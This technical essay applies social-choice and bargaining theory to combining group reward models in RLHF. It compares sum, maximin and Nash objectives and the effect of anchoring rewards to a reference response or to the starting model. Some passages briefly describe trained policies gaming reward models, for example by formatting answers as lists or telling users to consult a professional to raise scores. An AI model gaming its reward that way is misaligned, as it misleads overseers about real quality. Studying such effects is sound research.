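Economists faced the same difficulty with utility, the number that stands for how well off a person is. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individuals' rankings of three or more options into a social ranking can meet four conditions. The method must work for all possible individual rankings, follow unanimous preferences, have no dictator, and satisfy independence, which means that the social ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

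Arrow's method could use only rankings. In 1970, Amartya Sen extended the framework to methods that start from utility numbers, as Roberts (2006) describes in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*. Sen's approach is to specify which changes to the numbers carry no information and require that they leave the social ranking unchanged. For instance, if the zero of each person's scale is arbitrary, adding a different constant to each person's utilities must not affect the ranking.

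The table shows how the main rules respond to such changes. For the product, all values must be positive.

| Change to the groups' values | Sum | Maximin | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same amount for every group | Same ranking | Same ranking | Can change |
| Add a different amount for each group | Same ranking | Can change | Can change |
| Multiply by the same positive factor for every group | Same ranking | Same ranking | Same ranking |
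| Multiply by a different positive factor for each group | Can change | Can change | Same ranking |
| Apply the same increasing function to all values, such as the exponential | Can change | Same ranking | Can change |

Level comparability is all that maximin needs: any change that keeps all the levels in order leaves its ranking the same.

No refinement of maximin can work without level comparisons. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2, written (2, 2), with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1, written (3, 1). The sum rates them equally, and maximin prefers the first. If adding a separate constant to each half's utilities doesn't affect the ranking, we can add 1 to the second half's, which turns the pairs into (2, 3) and (3, 2). These differ only in which half gets more, so a rule that treats the halves alike must rate them equally.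 It must then also rate (2, 2) and (3, 1) equally, as the sum does.

The general version of this result is due to d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*. They proved that the utilitarian sum is the only rule that

- satisfies independence, so that the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities under those two,
- prefers an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody,
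- treats everyone alike, and
- gives the same ranking if we add a separate constant to each person's utilities, or multiply all utilities by a common factor.

If we replace the last condition with a requirement that only the order of utility levels matters, and add two more conditions, the only remaining rule is leximin. One requires that people who are indifferent between all the options not affect the choice. The other excludes the mirror image of leximin, which favours the best off. Roberts, who mapped many of these cases in 1980, describes a similar result for when we can compare levels but not gains. A rule must then in effect follow the utility of whoever holds a certain position in the order from worst off to best off, and a mild concern for equity makes that the lowest position. The rule is rather extreme, because a tiny loss to the worst-off person outweighs any gain to everyone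 else, which makes it even more important to identify that person correctly.

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, give a different argument for maximising the sum of utilities. They define a unit of utility as a change that raises everyone's utility by the same amount, such as an extra dollar when everyone values money equally. This unit fixes each person's utilities up to an additive constant. A planner who uses only comparisons that the common unit justifies, and who accepts Arrow's other conditions, must maximise the sum.

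Even if a unit of log-odds means the same for every group, the theorem also implies that rewards from Bradley–Terry models should be summed across groups. To use maximin, a developer has to add information about how reward levels compare across groups or give up one of the theorem's other conditions.

Halpern and colleagues describe work in which two comparisons per annotator, instead of one, are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population when rewards are linear in known features. They conclude that developers could then optimise any welfare function, but for maximin this holds only if the origin of the features already gives every group's reward a meaningful zero.

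A common zero is also not enough if the units differ. D'Aspremont and Gevers show that a common but movable zero, combined with a separate unit for each person, allows no comparisons between people. To see why, add 1 to everyone's utility and then double person 1's. A utility of u becomes 2u + 2 for person 1 and u + 1 for everyone else, so their constants differ. We can combine such steps to produce any set of separate constants, so level comparisons lose their meaning.

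A fixed zero is more useful. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, points out that if all utilities are positive and their zero is fixed, some rules satisfy Arrow's conditions even though each person's unit is arbitrary. Under some technical restrictions, these rules multiply people's utilities together, each raised to a fixed power. So a fixed zero alone could support a product of gains, as in Nash's theory of bargaining, but maximin also requires a common unit.

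### What an anchor costs

If we use an anchor from the same reward model, such as the reward of a standard refusal, we no longer need to know whether group 1 is worse off than group 2, but we do need to know whether group 1 has gained less than group 2 relative to the anchor.

A developer may set each group's zero point at the anchor for either of two reasons. The developer may believe that the groups are about equally well off there, so that equal gains imply equal levels and gains from the anchor are evidence about who is worst off. Or the developer may hold that fairness concerns gains from the anchor, whatever the levels were there. If group 1 is much worse off than group 2 at the anchor, the anchor is a mistake on the first view. It is still appropriate on the second, although it does nothing to correct the original inequality.

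If each group's gain is measured from its reward for the refusal, the ranking of two policies depends on something other than those policies. Suppose policy P gives groups 1 and 2 values of 3 and 1, and policy Q gives them 2 and 2. If both groups give the refusal a reward of 0, the lowest gain is 1 under P and 2 under Q, so maximin ranks Q higher. If group 1 gives the refusal a reward of 2 instead, its gains fall to 1 under P and 0 under Q, while group 2's stay at 1 and 2, so maximin ranks P higher. Neither group's values for P or Q have changed, so the reversal violates independence.

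D'Aspremont and Gevers explain that if each person's zero and unit are free, a meaningful comparison of gains takes at least three measurements, and so a third option. Two options give only one difference per person, with nothing to measure it against. A common unit makes the differences between P and Q comparable across people, which is enough for the sum. Maximin also requires a starting point, because it depends on who has gained least under each policy separately.

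One reason to resist is that independence reflects the reasonable idea that a choice between two options should depend on what happens to people under them. If neither P nor Q ever refuses to answer, it is hard to see why group 1's opinion of refusals should decide between them.

Annotators could also manipulate the anchors. Raising a group's anchor never lowers its weight, so annotators who want more influence could simply pick the reference response more often than they honestly would, without changing their other choices.

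Keeping independence also has a drawback. If developers have no information about levels and want to keep the other conditions, they have to accept the sum, which does not depend on how benefits are shared.

Strict independence is also hard to maintain, even for the sum. Roberts gives an example in which person 1 gains more from a change than either person 2 or person 3 loses. To tell whether the gain exceeds the two losses combined, we have to compare the amounts with differences involving other options. Roberts proves that if we can use only the order of the gains and losses between the two options at hand, the only acceptable rule adds up the utilities of two people and ignores everyone else. Reward models likewise rely on other answers to estimate the gap between two answers that annotators never compared directly.

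Arrow later saw a use for irrelevant alternatives, writing in 1967 that they "may permit empirically meaningful interpersonal comparisons" (quoted in Baccelli). Baccelli argues that whenever someone relaxes independence to escape Arrow's theorem, the resulting rule still compares people, using other options to do so. This supports the use of anchors, but it also means that an anchor can't make the comparison between groups neutral. Developers still have to argue that gains from the chosen anchor are the right thing to compare.

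*A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (Matt, Shilov and Bolognani, 2026) studies how to limit the output of household solar panels when the electricity grid can't take all of it. The paper explicitly assumes that utilities are not comparable between households, and instead uses two reference points for each household, a fallback and a best case. Its rule gives every household the same fraction of the distance between the two, which is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from bargaining theory. The paper shows that several existing schemes follow this rule and differ only in their reference points.

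Suppose two households can each generate 10 kW, they use 2 kW and 6 kW themselves, and the grid can take 6 kW from them in total. If the fallback is zero output and the best case is full output, each household may generate 7 kW, so they export 5 kW and 1 kW. If the fallback is instead each household's own consumption, they may generate 6 kW and 8 kW, and export 4 kW and 2 kW. Stating the reference points shows how the two schemes differ, so grid operators can defend their choice or change it.

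How much independence a developer gives up depends on the type of anchor. If the anchor is the reward of one fixed response, the ranking of two policies depends on that response, but adding another candidate policy does not change their order. If the anchor is the best value that a group could attain, a new candidate may raise that value and reverse the order of two existing policies. The case for giving up some independence is therefore stronger with a fixed response, provided that the developer can explain why gains should be measured from that response.

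## Anchoring to a reference response

Developers can fix each group's zero by choosing one answer to every prompt, the reference response y_ref(x), and measuring all other answers from it. The reference might be a standard refusal, an answer that a person wrote, or a sample from the starting model. Group g's centred reward is then

d_g(x, y) = r_g(x, y) − r_g(x, y_ref(x))

The free constant C_g(x) cancels in d_g for each prompt, as does any shift in the origin of the feature space. d_g is also easy to interpret because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, it is the predicted log-odds that a member of group g prefers the new answer to the reference, and σ(d_g) is the corresponding probability.

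If we average d_g over prompts and the policy's responses, we get the gain V_g(π) − a_g, where the anchor a_g is the average reward that group g's model gives to the reference responses.

Economists use the same method when they infer people's payoffs from their choices. According to *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they often assign a payoff of zero to taking no action, keeping the status quo or choosing an outside option, as Rust did in his 1987 model of engine replacement.

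### A shift that began as a convenience

In language models, the practice goes back at least to Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained a reward model on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, then shifted its scores so that "the reference summaries from our dataset achieve a mean score of 0". Each reference summary was written by the person who wrote the post. OpenAI did the same for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that the reward model's training loss is "invariant to shifts in reward", so the team added a bias so that "the labeler demonstrations achieve a mean score of 0".

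Subtracting the reference response's reward can't change which policy is best when there is one reward model, but with several, it determines how far behind each group appears to be at the start. Suppose the reference responses are demonstrations written by people who share group 1's tastes. Group 1 rates the demonstrations 3 points above the starting model's average answer, and group 2 rates them only half a point above it. After the subtraction, the starting model has a value of −3 for group 1 and −0.5 for group 2, so maximin begins by improving the model for group 1, which gets more influence because it likes the demonstrations more.

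Both teams subtracted a single number for all prompts, which leaves the differences between prompts in place. A single number is enough for comparing average values only if the references and the policy's answers cover the same mix of prompts. InstructGPT's did not, because the demonstrations answered about 13,000 prompts, some written by the labelers, while the reinforcement learning used about 31,000 prompts, all from customers. If a group's constants differ between the two sets, part of the difference stays in its gain. Subtracting the reference's reward on each prompt avoids this.

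A human-written reference is also not always a high standard. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred summaries from a small model trained on human feedback to the original authors' summaries 61% of the time. On a set of news articles, their labelers preferred the article's first three sentences to the reference summary.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained sets of reward models on the same comparisons and combined their scores, for instance by taking the median or the minimum. They write that such statistics are "meaningless" if the models have different constants C(x). Taking the minimum over groups is the same operation as taking it over reward models, so the warning also applies to MaxMin-RLHF.

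To fix this, they penalise the square of r(x, y1) + r(x, y2), which centres the rewards for each training pair on zero. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) describes a similar penalty, added because the scores fluctuated during training. Eisenstein and colleagues' models shared a reference because they all learned from the same pairs, whereas groups that have judged different answers do not share one.

### Contrastive rewards

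In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sample k answers to each prompt from the starting model and score them before reinforcement learning begins. During training, the reward of a new answer is its score minus the average score of the k answers to the same prompt. With a large k, this average approaches the starting model's average reward, which can also serve as a bargaining fallback.

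They compared the resulting models with ordinary PPO on 100 prompts for each of three tasks. GPT-4 judged the pairs of responses, and human annotators decided the unclear cases. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

| Answers sampled per prompt | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 11.7 | 14.7 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 17.7 | 18.5 | 28.0 |

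The margins have standard errors of about 7 to 9 points, so only the larger differences are meaningful. Shen and colleagues attribute the weak results with one sample to the noise in a single random answer.

Centring helped, which is a little surprising because subtracting a function of the prompt doesn't change the optimal policy. Shen and colleagues also multiplied the centred rewards by a varying factor to restore their original scale, so the improvement must come from that or from how training proceeds.

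### Why a non-linear transform needs a reference

For a single reward, the choice of reference affects the optimal policy only when developers apply a nonlinear function to the reward. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) ask which increasing function is best. Any increasing function of the reward ranks answers in the same order, but different functions lead to different policies.

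Suppose a developer trains on log σ(r) instead of r, and two answers have rewards of 1 and 0. The transformed rewards are −0.31 and −0.69, a gap of 0.38. If we add 5 to both original rewards, the gap shrinks to 0.004 and training barely favors the better answer. If we subtract 5 instead, the gap grows to 0.99. All three sets of rewards predict the same comparisons, so the effect of the transform depends on a constant that the comparison data don't determine.

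Wang and colleagues solve this by defining a good answer as one that a person would prefer to the reference. Their goal is a model that produces the starting model's answers, conditional on those answers being good. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying the starting model's probabilities by the chance that each answer is good. An exponent controls how strongly that chance counts:

π_target(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/β)

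The optimal policy for a reward u is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(u(x, y)/β), so it matches this target if u is the logarithm of P(good | x, y). The Bradley–Terry formula gives that probability as σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reward of the reference response, so

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

(A model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels has a zero already, and then log σ(r) is enough.)

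u rises one for one with the reward well below the reference and flattens out well above it. Suppose people would prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Few people would notice the difference between the two answers, but with β at 1, training on raw rewards multiplies the probability of the second relative to the first by about 10. Training on u multiplies it by 1.01.

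To combine several properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, Wang and colleagues add up the transformed rewards. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so if the judgements on each property are independent for a given prompt and answer, the total is the log-probability that the answer is good in every respect. In one of their examples, answer 1 beats its reference 90% of the time on both properties, and answer 0 does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The raw rewards, which are log-odds, add up to 4.39 for both answers. The transformed sum favours answer 1, because its probabilities multiply to 0.81 and those of answer 0 multiply to 0.45.

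For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used several variations of a canned refusal, "I can't answer that", as the reference. A refusal is too low a standard for helpfulness, so for that they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the starting model and used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the answers' rewards.

They tested the method with PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model, and 220-million-parameter reward models trained on half of 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and half of 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Policies trained on the transformed reward had higher win rates than those trained on the raw reward at every distance from the starting model, whether the judge was a larger reward model or PaLM 2. These policies also relied less on tricks that raise the score, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional. Centring without the transform made no difference,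 as the theory predicts, and the transform without centring made results worse.

When training for both properties, Wang and colleagues compared the transformed sum with weighted sums of raw rewards at nine different weights. They counted an answer as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum won more often, including when they picked the best of up to 191 samples, which gives a policy little opportunity to exploit the reward model. This test somewhat favours the transformed sum, because only the transformed sum aims at answers that are good on both properties.

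A later comparison was less favourable to Wang and colleagues' transform. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B with several reward transforms and measured length-adjusted win rates against the starting model. Plain PPO had a win rate of 0.1%. Wang and colleagues' transform reached 47.6%, slightly below the starting model, and Fu and colleagues' own method reached 70.8%. The two papers' results are compatible because Fu and colleagues used a weak KL penalty and one fixed training length, while Wang and colleagues compared policies at many penalty strengths. The results suggest that the transform needs a fairly strong penalty to work well.

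### From properties to groups

Wang and colleagues want an answer that satisfies every property, and contrast this with combining the preferences of different people. But the formula also works if we replace properties with groups:

U(x, y) = Σ_g log σ(d_g(x, y))

This is the log-probability that randomly chosen members, one from each group, would all prefer the answer to the reference. Independence is easier to assume here because the members can judge separately.

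The sum resembles a worst-off rule because a group counts for less as it becomes better served. A small increase in d_g raises U by that increase times 1 − σ(d_g), the chance that the group still prefers the reference. A group that prefers the new answer 10% of the time therefore has nine times the influence of a group that prefers it 90% of the time.

The rule resembles maximin more closely when the groups are further above the reference. When all of them are well above it, log σ(d) is close to −e^(−d), and the lowest gain dominates the sum. The rule then prefers gains of (5, 5) to (4, 8), although the second pair has the higher total. When all groups are well below the reference, log σ(d) is close to d, so the rule approximately adds up the gains. It prefers (−8, −4) to (−6.1, −6.1), although the worst-off group does better under the second. So if the reference is very hard to beat, the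 rule gives little special protection to the worst-off group.

The transformed sum also applies to each answer separately, so it penalises every answer that one group strongly dislikes, even if that group does well on other prompts. Maximin on average values, by contrast, allows a model to give group 1 its favourite recipes and group 2 its favourite letters.

Wang and colleagues note that references act as weights. If one reward has a low reference, it flattens out early and training concentrates on the other. To give helpfulness somewhat more weight in reinforcement learning, they raised its reference from the median to the 75th percentile. This is ordinary tuning when the rewards measure two properties of one product, but with two groups of people it would mean adjusting how much each group counts until the results look good.

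### Gains and win rates

Win rate against the reference is the more familiar measure. The InstructGPT team used it as their main metric, with an earlier model as the baseline, and Chakraborty and colleagues used it to evaluate MaxMin-RLHF. For one answer to one prompt, the win rate is σ(d_g), which rises with the gain, so both measures rank the groups in the same order, but the rankings can differ when the measures are averaged over many answers or prompts.

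Suppose two prompts are equally common. The policy's answers to them have centred rewards of 6 and −1 for group 1, and 1 and 1 for group 2.

| | Average gain | Win rate | Average log win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2.5 | 63% | −0.66 |
| Group 2 | 1.0 | 73% | −0.31 |

Group 2 is worse off by average gain, but group 1 is worse off by win rate, because its very good answer to the first prompt counts as only one win. Group 1 is also worse off under Wang and colleagues' transform. Average gain and win rate can also disagree on a single prompt if the policy gives each of two different answers half the time.

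Developers can also train on win rates directly. Fu and colleagues' method, Preference as Reward, replaces the reward with σ(r − r_ref), the modelled probability that the new answer beats a sample from the starting model. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of the starting model's answers that a new answer outscores. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to compare answers in pairs, instead of a numerical reward model. The reward depends on how an answer ranks against other samples or against a few fixed anchor responses. In the paper's tests, this raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat answers, from 35.8% to 41.3%.

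Win rates are preferable in practice because reward models are least reliable at the top of their range. Fu and colleagues found that modelled preferences matched an outside judge's verdicts fairly well up to about 80%, and less well above that. A preference of 80% corresponds to a gain of only 1.4. Group 1 looks better off by average gain only because of its gain of 6, which is far above this point.

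But a win rate doesn't measure how much people gain or lose. If an answer's d rises from −8 to −4 for some group, its win rate rises only from 0.03% to 1.8%, while the transformed reward log σ(d) rises by almost 4 points.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use an inequality that limits how far win rates and average utility can diverge. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that she prefers an answer with utility u to one with utility v with probability σ(s(u − v)). The number s measures how decisively people choose. Then

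2σ(s(u − v)) − 1 ≤ 2s(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(s) − ½)/s

The left side is the chance that the first answer wins minus the chance that it loses. For a group with a win rate of 50%, this averages zero, so the group's average utility is at least 4ℓ times its average under the reference. This lower bound is 92% of the reference's utility if s is 1, 39% if s is 5, and 20% if s is 10. The worst cases occur when a few members lose a lot and many others gain a little.

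Real groups may be far from these worst cases. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to test an algorithm that learns only from comparisons and serves each group differently. Even for the worst-served group, the best single choice would have given only 1.08 times as much utility on average as the algorithm did. But such ratios require a meaningful zero, which the 0-to-1 scale provides by assumption.

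### Choosing a reference that groups can share

Groups can have different levels of welfare under the same reference answer. Suppose a model can refuse a medical question or give a basic answer. Patients prefer the basic answer 98% of the time, a reward gain of 4. Doctors prefer it 73% of the time, a gain of 1, because they can easily look the information up. With the refusal as the anchor, maximin prioritizes improving the answer for doctors. But patients gain more because a refusal leaves them with nothing, and they may still be worse off than the doctors after getting the basic answer.

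The economists' version of the method allows for a correction. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that the payoff of the reference action can be set to a known value other than zero. If outside evidence showed that a refusal leaves patients 3.5 units worse off than doctors, a developer could start the patients at −3.5. The basic answer would then bring them to 0.5, below the doctors' 1. But this correction requires comparing the groups' levels, which the anchor was meant to replace.

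The reference may also be unlike anything in the comparison data. For example, annotators may never have compared a canned refusal with anything, so each group's reward model has to extrapolate to score it. Eisenstein and colleagues show how much such scores can vary. They trained 25 reward models per task and model size, which differed only in their random seeds. On the summarisation task, the models' accuracy on familiar data varied by less than a percentage point. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each scored the same 16 new summaries, they gave the top score to different summaries more than half the time.

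The simplest remedy is to have every group's annotators compare the reference with other answers. Stiennon and colleagues included the human-written summaries in their comparisons. It helps if the reference sometimes wins. With 100 comparisons, the log-odds have a standard error of 0.2 if the reference wins half of them, but about 1 if it wins only one. A refusal that always loses has no finite score. Building all the group reward models from the same pretrained model may also help, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that such models agree more. An error that raises every group's anchor equally does no harm under maximin.

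Even on familiar answers, a single score is noisy. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that when ten reward models trained on the same data scored the same answer, their scores had variances of 3 to 14 (standard deviations of about 1.7 to 3.7). Constant offsets between the models didn't explain all of this disagreement, and an anchor removes only the offsets. If the remaining errors in the reference scores are independent across prompts, they mostly average out. With a standard deviation of 2 and 1,000 prompts, the error in the anchor is about 0.06. But if the reference is the same refusal every time, the reward model may make a similar error on every prompt, which shifts the group's whole gain.

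Shen and colleagues' results suggest that averaging over several references reduces the independent part of the noise. Fu and colleagues found that one reference per prompt worked about as well as ten, but they trained with a single reward model, where an error in the reference shifts the rewards of all answers to that prompt together. With several groups, the same error can change which group is worst off.

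A percentile reference, such as the one Wang and colleagues used for helpfulness, is set separately for each group, not by one answer that all groups score. Group 1's 85th percentile is the score of an answer that group 1 likes, and group 2's may be the score of a quite different answer. If the groups have opposed tastes, there may be no answer that reaches both scores.

A percentile anchor also depends on how widely a group's rewards vary. For a bell-shaped distribution, the 85th percentile is about 1.04 standard deviations above the mean. If the starting model's rewards have a standard deviation of 1 for group 1 and 3 for group 2, the groups' average gains over this anchor start at −1.04 and −3.11. Maximin therefore starts by prioritizing group 2, only because its measured preferences are stronger. Anchoring to the median removes this effect when the distribution is symmetric, because the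 median then equals the starting model's average reward.

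## Anchoring to the starting model as a bargaining fallback

A developer can also measure each group's gain relative to the starting model instead of one chosen answer. The anchor is then the group's average reward under that model, V_g(π_ref), and a positive gain means fine-tuning has left the group better off on average. Economists have long analysed bargaining similarly, by comparing each possible deal with what the parties would get without one.

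### Nash's solution and two alternatives

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considers two people who can cooperate in several ways and must agree on one. Each deal gives them a pair of utilities. They can also toss a coin between two deals, which makes the set of available pairs convex. If they don't cooperate, they get the pair d, which economists call the disagreement point. Nash sets both utilities to zero there, which fixes the additive constant in each person's utility but leaves its unit free.

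Nash then looks for a rule that picks one deal in every such problem and meets four conditions:

- No available deal is better for both people than the one it picks.
- If swapping the two people would leave the problem unchanged, they gain equally.
- Changing the zero or the unit of one person's utility doesn't change the deal.
- If some of the deals that the rule did not pick become unavailable, it still picks the same deal.

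The only rule that meets all four conditions picks the deal with the highest product of gains, (u_1 − d_1) × (u_2 − d_2). To prove this, Nash rescales the utilities so that this deal has gains of (1, 1). No deal's gains can then add up to more than 2. If they did, a lottery with a small chance of that deal and (1, 1) otherwise would have a product above 1. All the deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set in which the gains add up to at most 2. In that set, the rule must pick (1, 1) by the first two conditions, and by the fourth it still picks (1, 1) when we remove the extra deals.

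In Nash's main example, Bill and Jack swap belongings without money. The product of their gains is highest when Bill gives Jack a book, whip, ball and bat for a pen, toy and knife. Bill then gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5.

Two later solutions each give up one of Nash's conditions. *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) analyses the egalitarian solution, which maximises the smallest gain and is therefore maximin with the disagreement point as the anchor. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) presents the other, which finds the most that each party could gain without leaving anyone below the fallback, then gives every party the same fraction of their own maximum.

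Bill could gain at most 18 and Jack at most 8.5. If they can use a lottery to decide who gets an item, the three solutions differ only in who ends up with Jack's knife, which is worth 6 to Bill and 2 to Jack.

| Solution | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | Chance that Jack keeps the knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 12 | 5 | 0% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 11.2 | 5.3 | 14% |
| Egalitarian | 6.75 | 6.75 | 87.5% |

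Now suppose we double all of Jack's utilities, which changes none of his preferences. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky deals stay the same. Under the egalitarian solution, Jack counts as having gained more, so his chance of keeping the knife falls from 87.5% to 20%.

In general, the solutions respond as follows when we rescale each party's utilities, including the utility of the fallback.

| Solution | Add a separate constant for each party | Multiply by a separate factor for each party |
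|---|---|---|
| Nash | Same deal | Same deal |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Same deal | Same deal |
| Egalitarian | Same deal | Can change |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is not sensitive to scale. Multiplying a party's utilities by a factor multiplies both its gain and its largest possible gain, so the ratio between them doesn't change. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) mistakenly lists the solution as sensitive to scale.

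Nash's solution therefore needs an anchor but no common unit, while the egalitarian solution needs both. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes this as a division within bargaining theory. Utilities are numbers without concrete meaning in the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, but are assumed to measure something, such as willingness to pay, in the egalitarian solution.

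This is an advantage of Nash's solution for reward models, whose units depend on how consistently a group's members choose. But it protects the worst-off group less. Baek and Farias (2021) explain in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* that Nash's solution favours a transfer whenever one party's gain rises by a larger percentage than the other's falls. For example, it would cut one group's gain from 1 to 0.6 to raise another's from 5 to 10.

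All three solutions can change when a distortion stretches one part of a scale more than another. Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025) warn in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* that such distortions can arise when developers fit numerical utilities to comparisons, as in RLHF. In their example, two parties choose a point x between 0 and 1. Party 1's cost is x², party 2's is (x − 1)², and each has a cost of 1 if they disagree. Both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions pick the midpoint. If we replace party 1's cost with x⁴, which ranks the points in the same order, the Nash solution moves to about 0.6, further from the point that party 1 prefers.

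### The starting model as the disagreement point

To apply this to fine-tuning, we can treat the groups as the parties, the policies as the deals and the starting model as the fallback, so that d_g = V_g(π_ref). The egalitarian solution with a KL penalty is then

maximise over π: min_g [V_g(π) − V_g(π_ref)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The additive constants cancel, as they do with a reference response. A developer can estimate V_g(π_ref) by sampling answers from the starting model and averaging their rewards, as Shen and colleagues did for a single reward model. Annotators have often compared answers from this model or a similar one, so the rewards for its answers should be more reliable than the reward for a refusal that no annotator has compared with another response.

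At the starting model, every group's gain is zero and so is the KL penalty, which makes the objective zero. The best policy π* can't score lower than that, so

min_g [V_g(π*) − V_g(π_ref)] ≥ β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≥ 0

Every group therefore gains at least β times the distance that the policy has moved.

Using raw values does not guarantee this. In the three-answer case with β = 0.25, an arbitrary difference of 0.5 between the groups' constants lowers one group's value from 0.5 under the starting model to 0.25. Anchoring to the starting values leaves the policy unchanged.

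If some policy π′ is better than the starting model for every group, fine-tuning makes some progress however large β is. Suppose the model follows π′ with a small probability ε and the starting model otherwise. Each group's gain grows in proportion to ε, but the KL penalty grows only in proportion to ε², so the objective is above zero for a small enough ε.

The guarantee applies only to group averages, so it doesn't ensure that nobody loses. A group that gains 3 on recipes and loses 1 on letters counts as having gained 1 if the two are equally common. Members whose tastes differ from the rest of their group can lose while the group gains, and people who belong to none of the groups have no protection.

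The guarantee also applies only to measured rewards. Fu and colleagues' plain PPO model, for instance, almost always lost to its starting model. Developers should therefore check each group's gain with fresh annotators or a separate judge. Training may also stop short of the best policy, but this is easy to detect, because a negative estimated gain for any group means the starting model would have scored better.

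Nash's solution gives a different objective:

maximise over π: Σ_g ln[V_g(π) − V_g(π_ref)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Multiplying one group's rewards by k adds ln k to this sum for every policy, so the best policy doesn't change and β needs no adjustment. A small increase in a group's value raises the sum in inverse proportion to the group's gain so far. The same small increase therefore raises the sum four times as much for a group that has gained 0.5 as for one that has gained 2.

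The Nash objective has no finite value at the starting model, where every gain is zero, so training must start from a policy that is already slightly better for everyone. A few steps of maximin training could produce such a policy, if one exists. Nash's theory covers only cases where both people could gain. The MaxMin-RLHF results suggest that mutual gains are possible even for groups with opposite instructions, though the measured gains were small.

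The comparison with bargaining is limited because annotators can't veto the new model. In bargaining, as Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, a deal needs everyone's consent, and any one party can bring about the disagreement point by refusing. The developer is more like an arbitrator, so the case for this anchor has to rest on the idea that the new model should benefit everyone compared with the old one, rather than on what a group could threaten to do.

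### Other fallbacks

Garrido-Merchán describes the disagreement point in reinforcement learning as the fallback that "a designer must specify and usually leaves implicit". The starting model is a convenient choice because developers already have it, but the outcome without an agreement can be defined in several other ways.

One possible fallback is having no model at all. This is the natural comparison if the question is whether a group benefits from the technology, but a reward model can only score text, so it can't measure how patients fare when they have to wait for an appointment instead. A developer would need outside evidence or have to use a refusal's score as a rough substitute.

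A second is the product that people use now. The starting model may be an internal checkpoint that no user has ever seen, so a promise not to fall below it may mean little to them. The deployed product gives the promise more substance, but it weakens the mathematical guarantee if the KL penalty still refers to the starting model. At the deployed policy π_dep every gain is zero but the penalty is not, so all we know is that

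min_g [V_g(π*) − V_g(π_dep)] ≥ β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − β · KL(π_dep ‖ π_ref)

If β is 0.1 and the deployed model has a KL divergence of 10 from the starting model, a group could lose up to 1 point of reward. The developer can restore the guarantee by measuring the KL penalty from the deployed model too.

The fallback could also be a model trained for one group alone. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties, such as states or companies, that could build an AI system together. If they can't agree on what it should do, they may each get their own.

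Baek and Farias use this kind of fallback in a problem where groups learn from each other's experience. In a clinical trial, for example, some patients receive a treatment that turns out to be worse, and what doctors learn from this helps later patients in every group. Each group's fallback is how well it would do if it learned only from its own members.

In a simplified version of their smallest example, 100 trials of an inferior treatment are enough to rule it out for both groups, and each trial causes a loss of 1 for a patient from group A or 2 for a patient from group B. Alone, group A would lose 100 and group B would lose 200. If they share information, the total loss is lowest when group A takes part in all 100 trials.

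| Rule | Trials in group A | A saves | B saves | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total cost | 100 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Nash | 50 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Egalitarian | 33 | 67 | 67 | 133 |

Under the first rule, group A gains nothing from cooperating and group B bears none of the loss. Baek and Farias prove that, under broad conditions, every policy that minimises the total loss has this defect. Their algorithms achieve the Nash solution, which they show keeps at least on the order of 1/√G of the largest possible reduction in total loss, where G is the number of groups.

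This fallback works less well for a single shared language model. In the trial, each group receives its own treatment, so pooled knowledge can help everyone. But with enough data, a model trained for group g alone is by definition the best model for that group, so no shared model can beat it. Every gain is therefore zero or negative, and the groups have nothing to bargain over. The anchor is then each group's best attainable value, and maximin minimises the largest regret.

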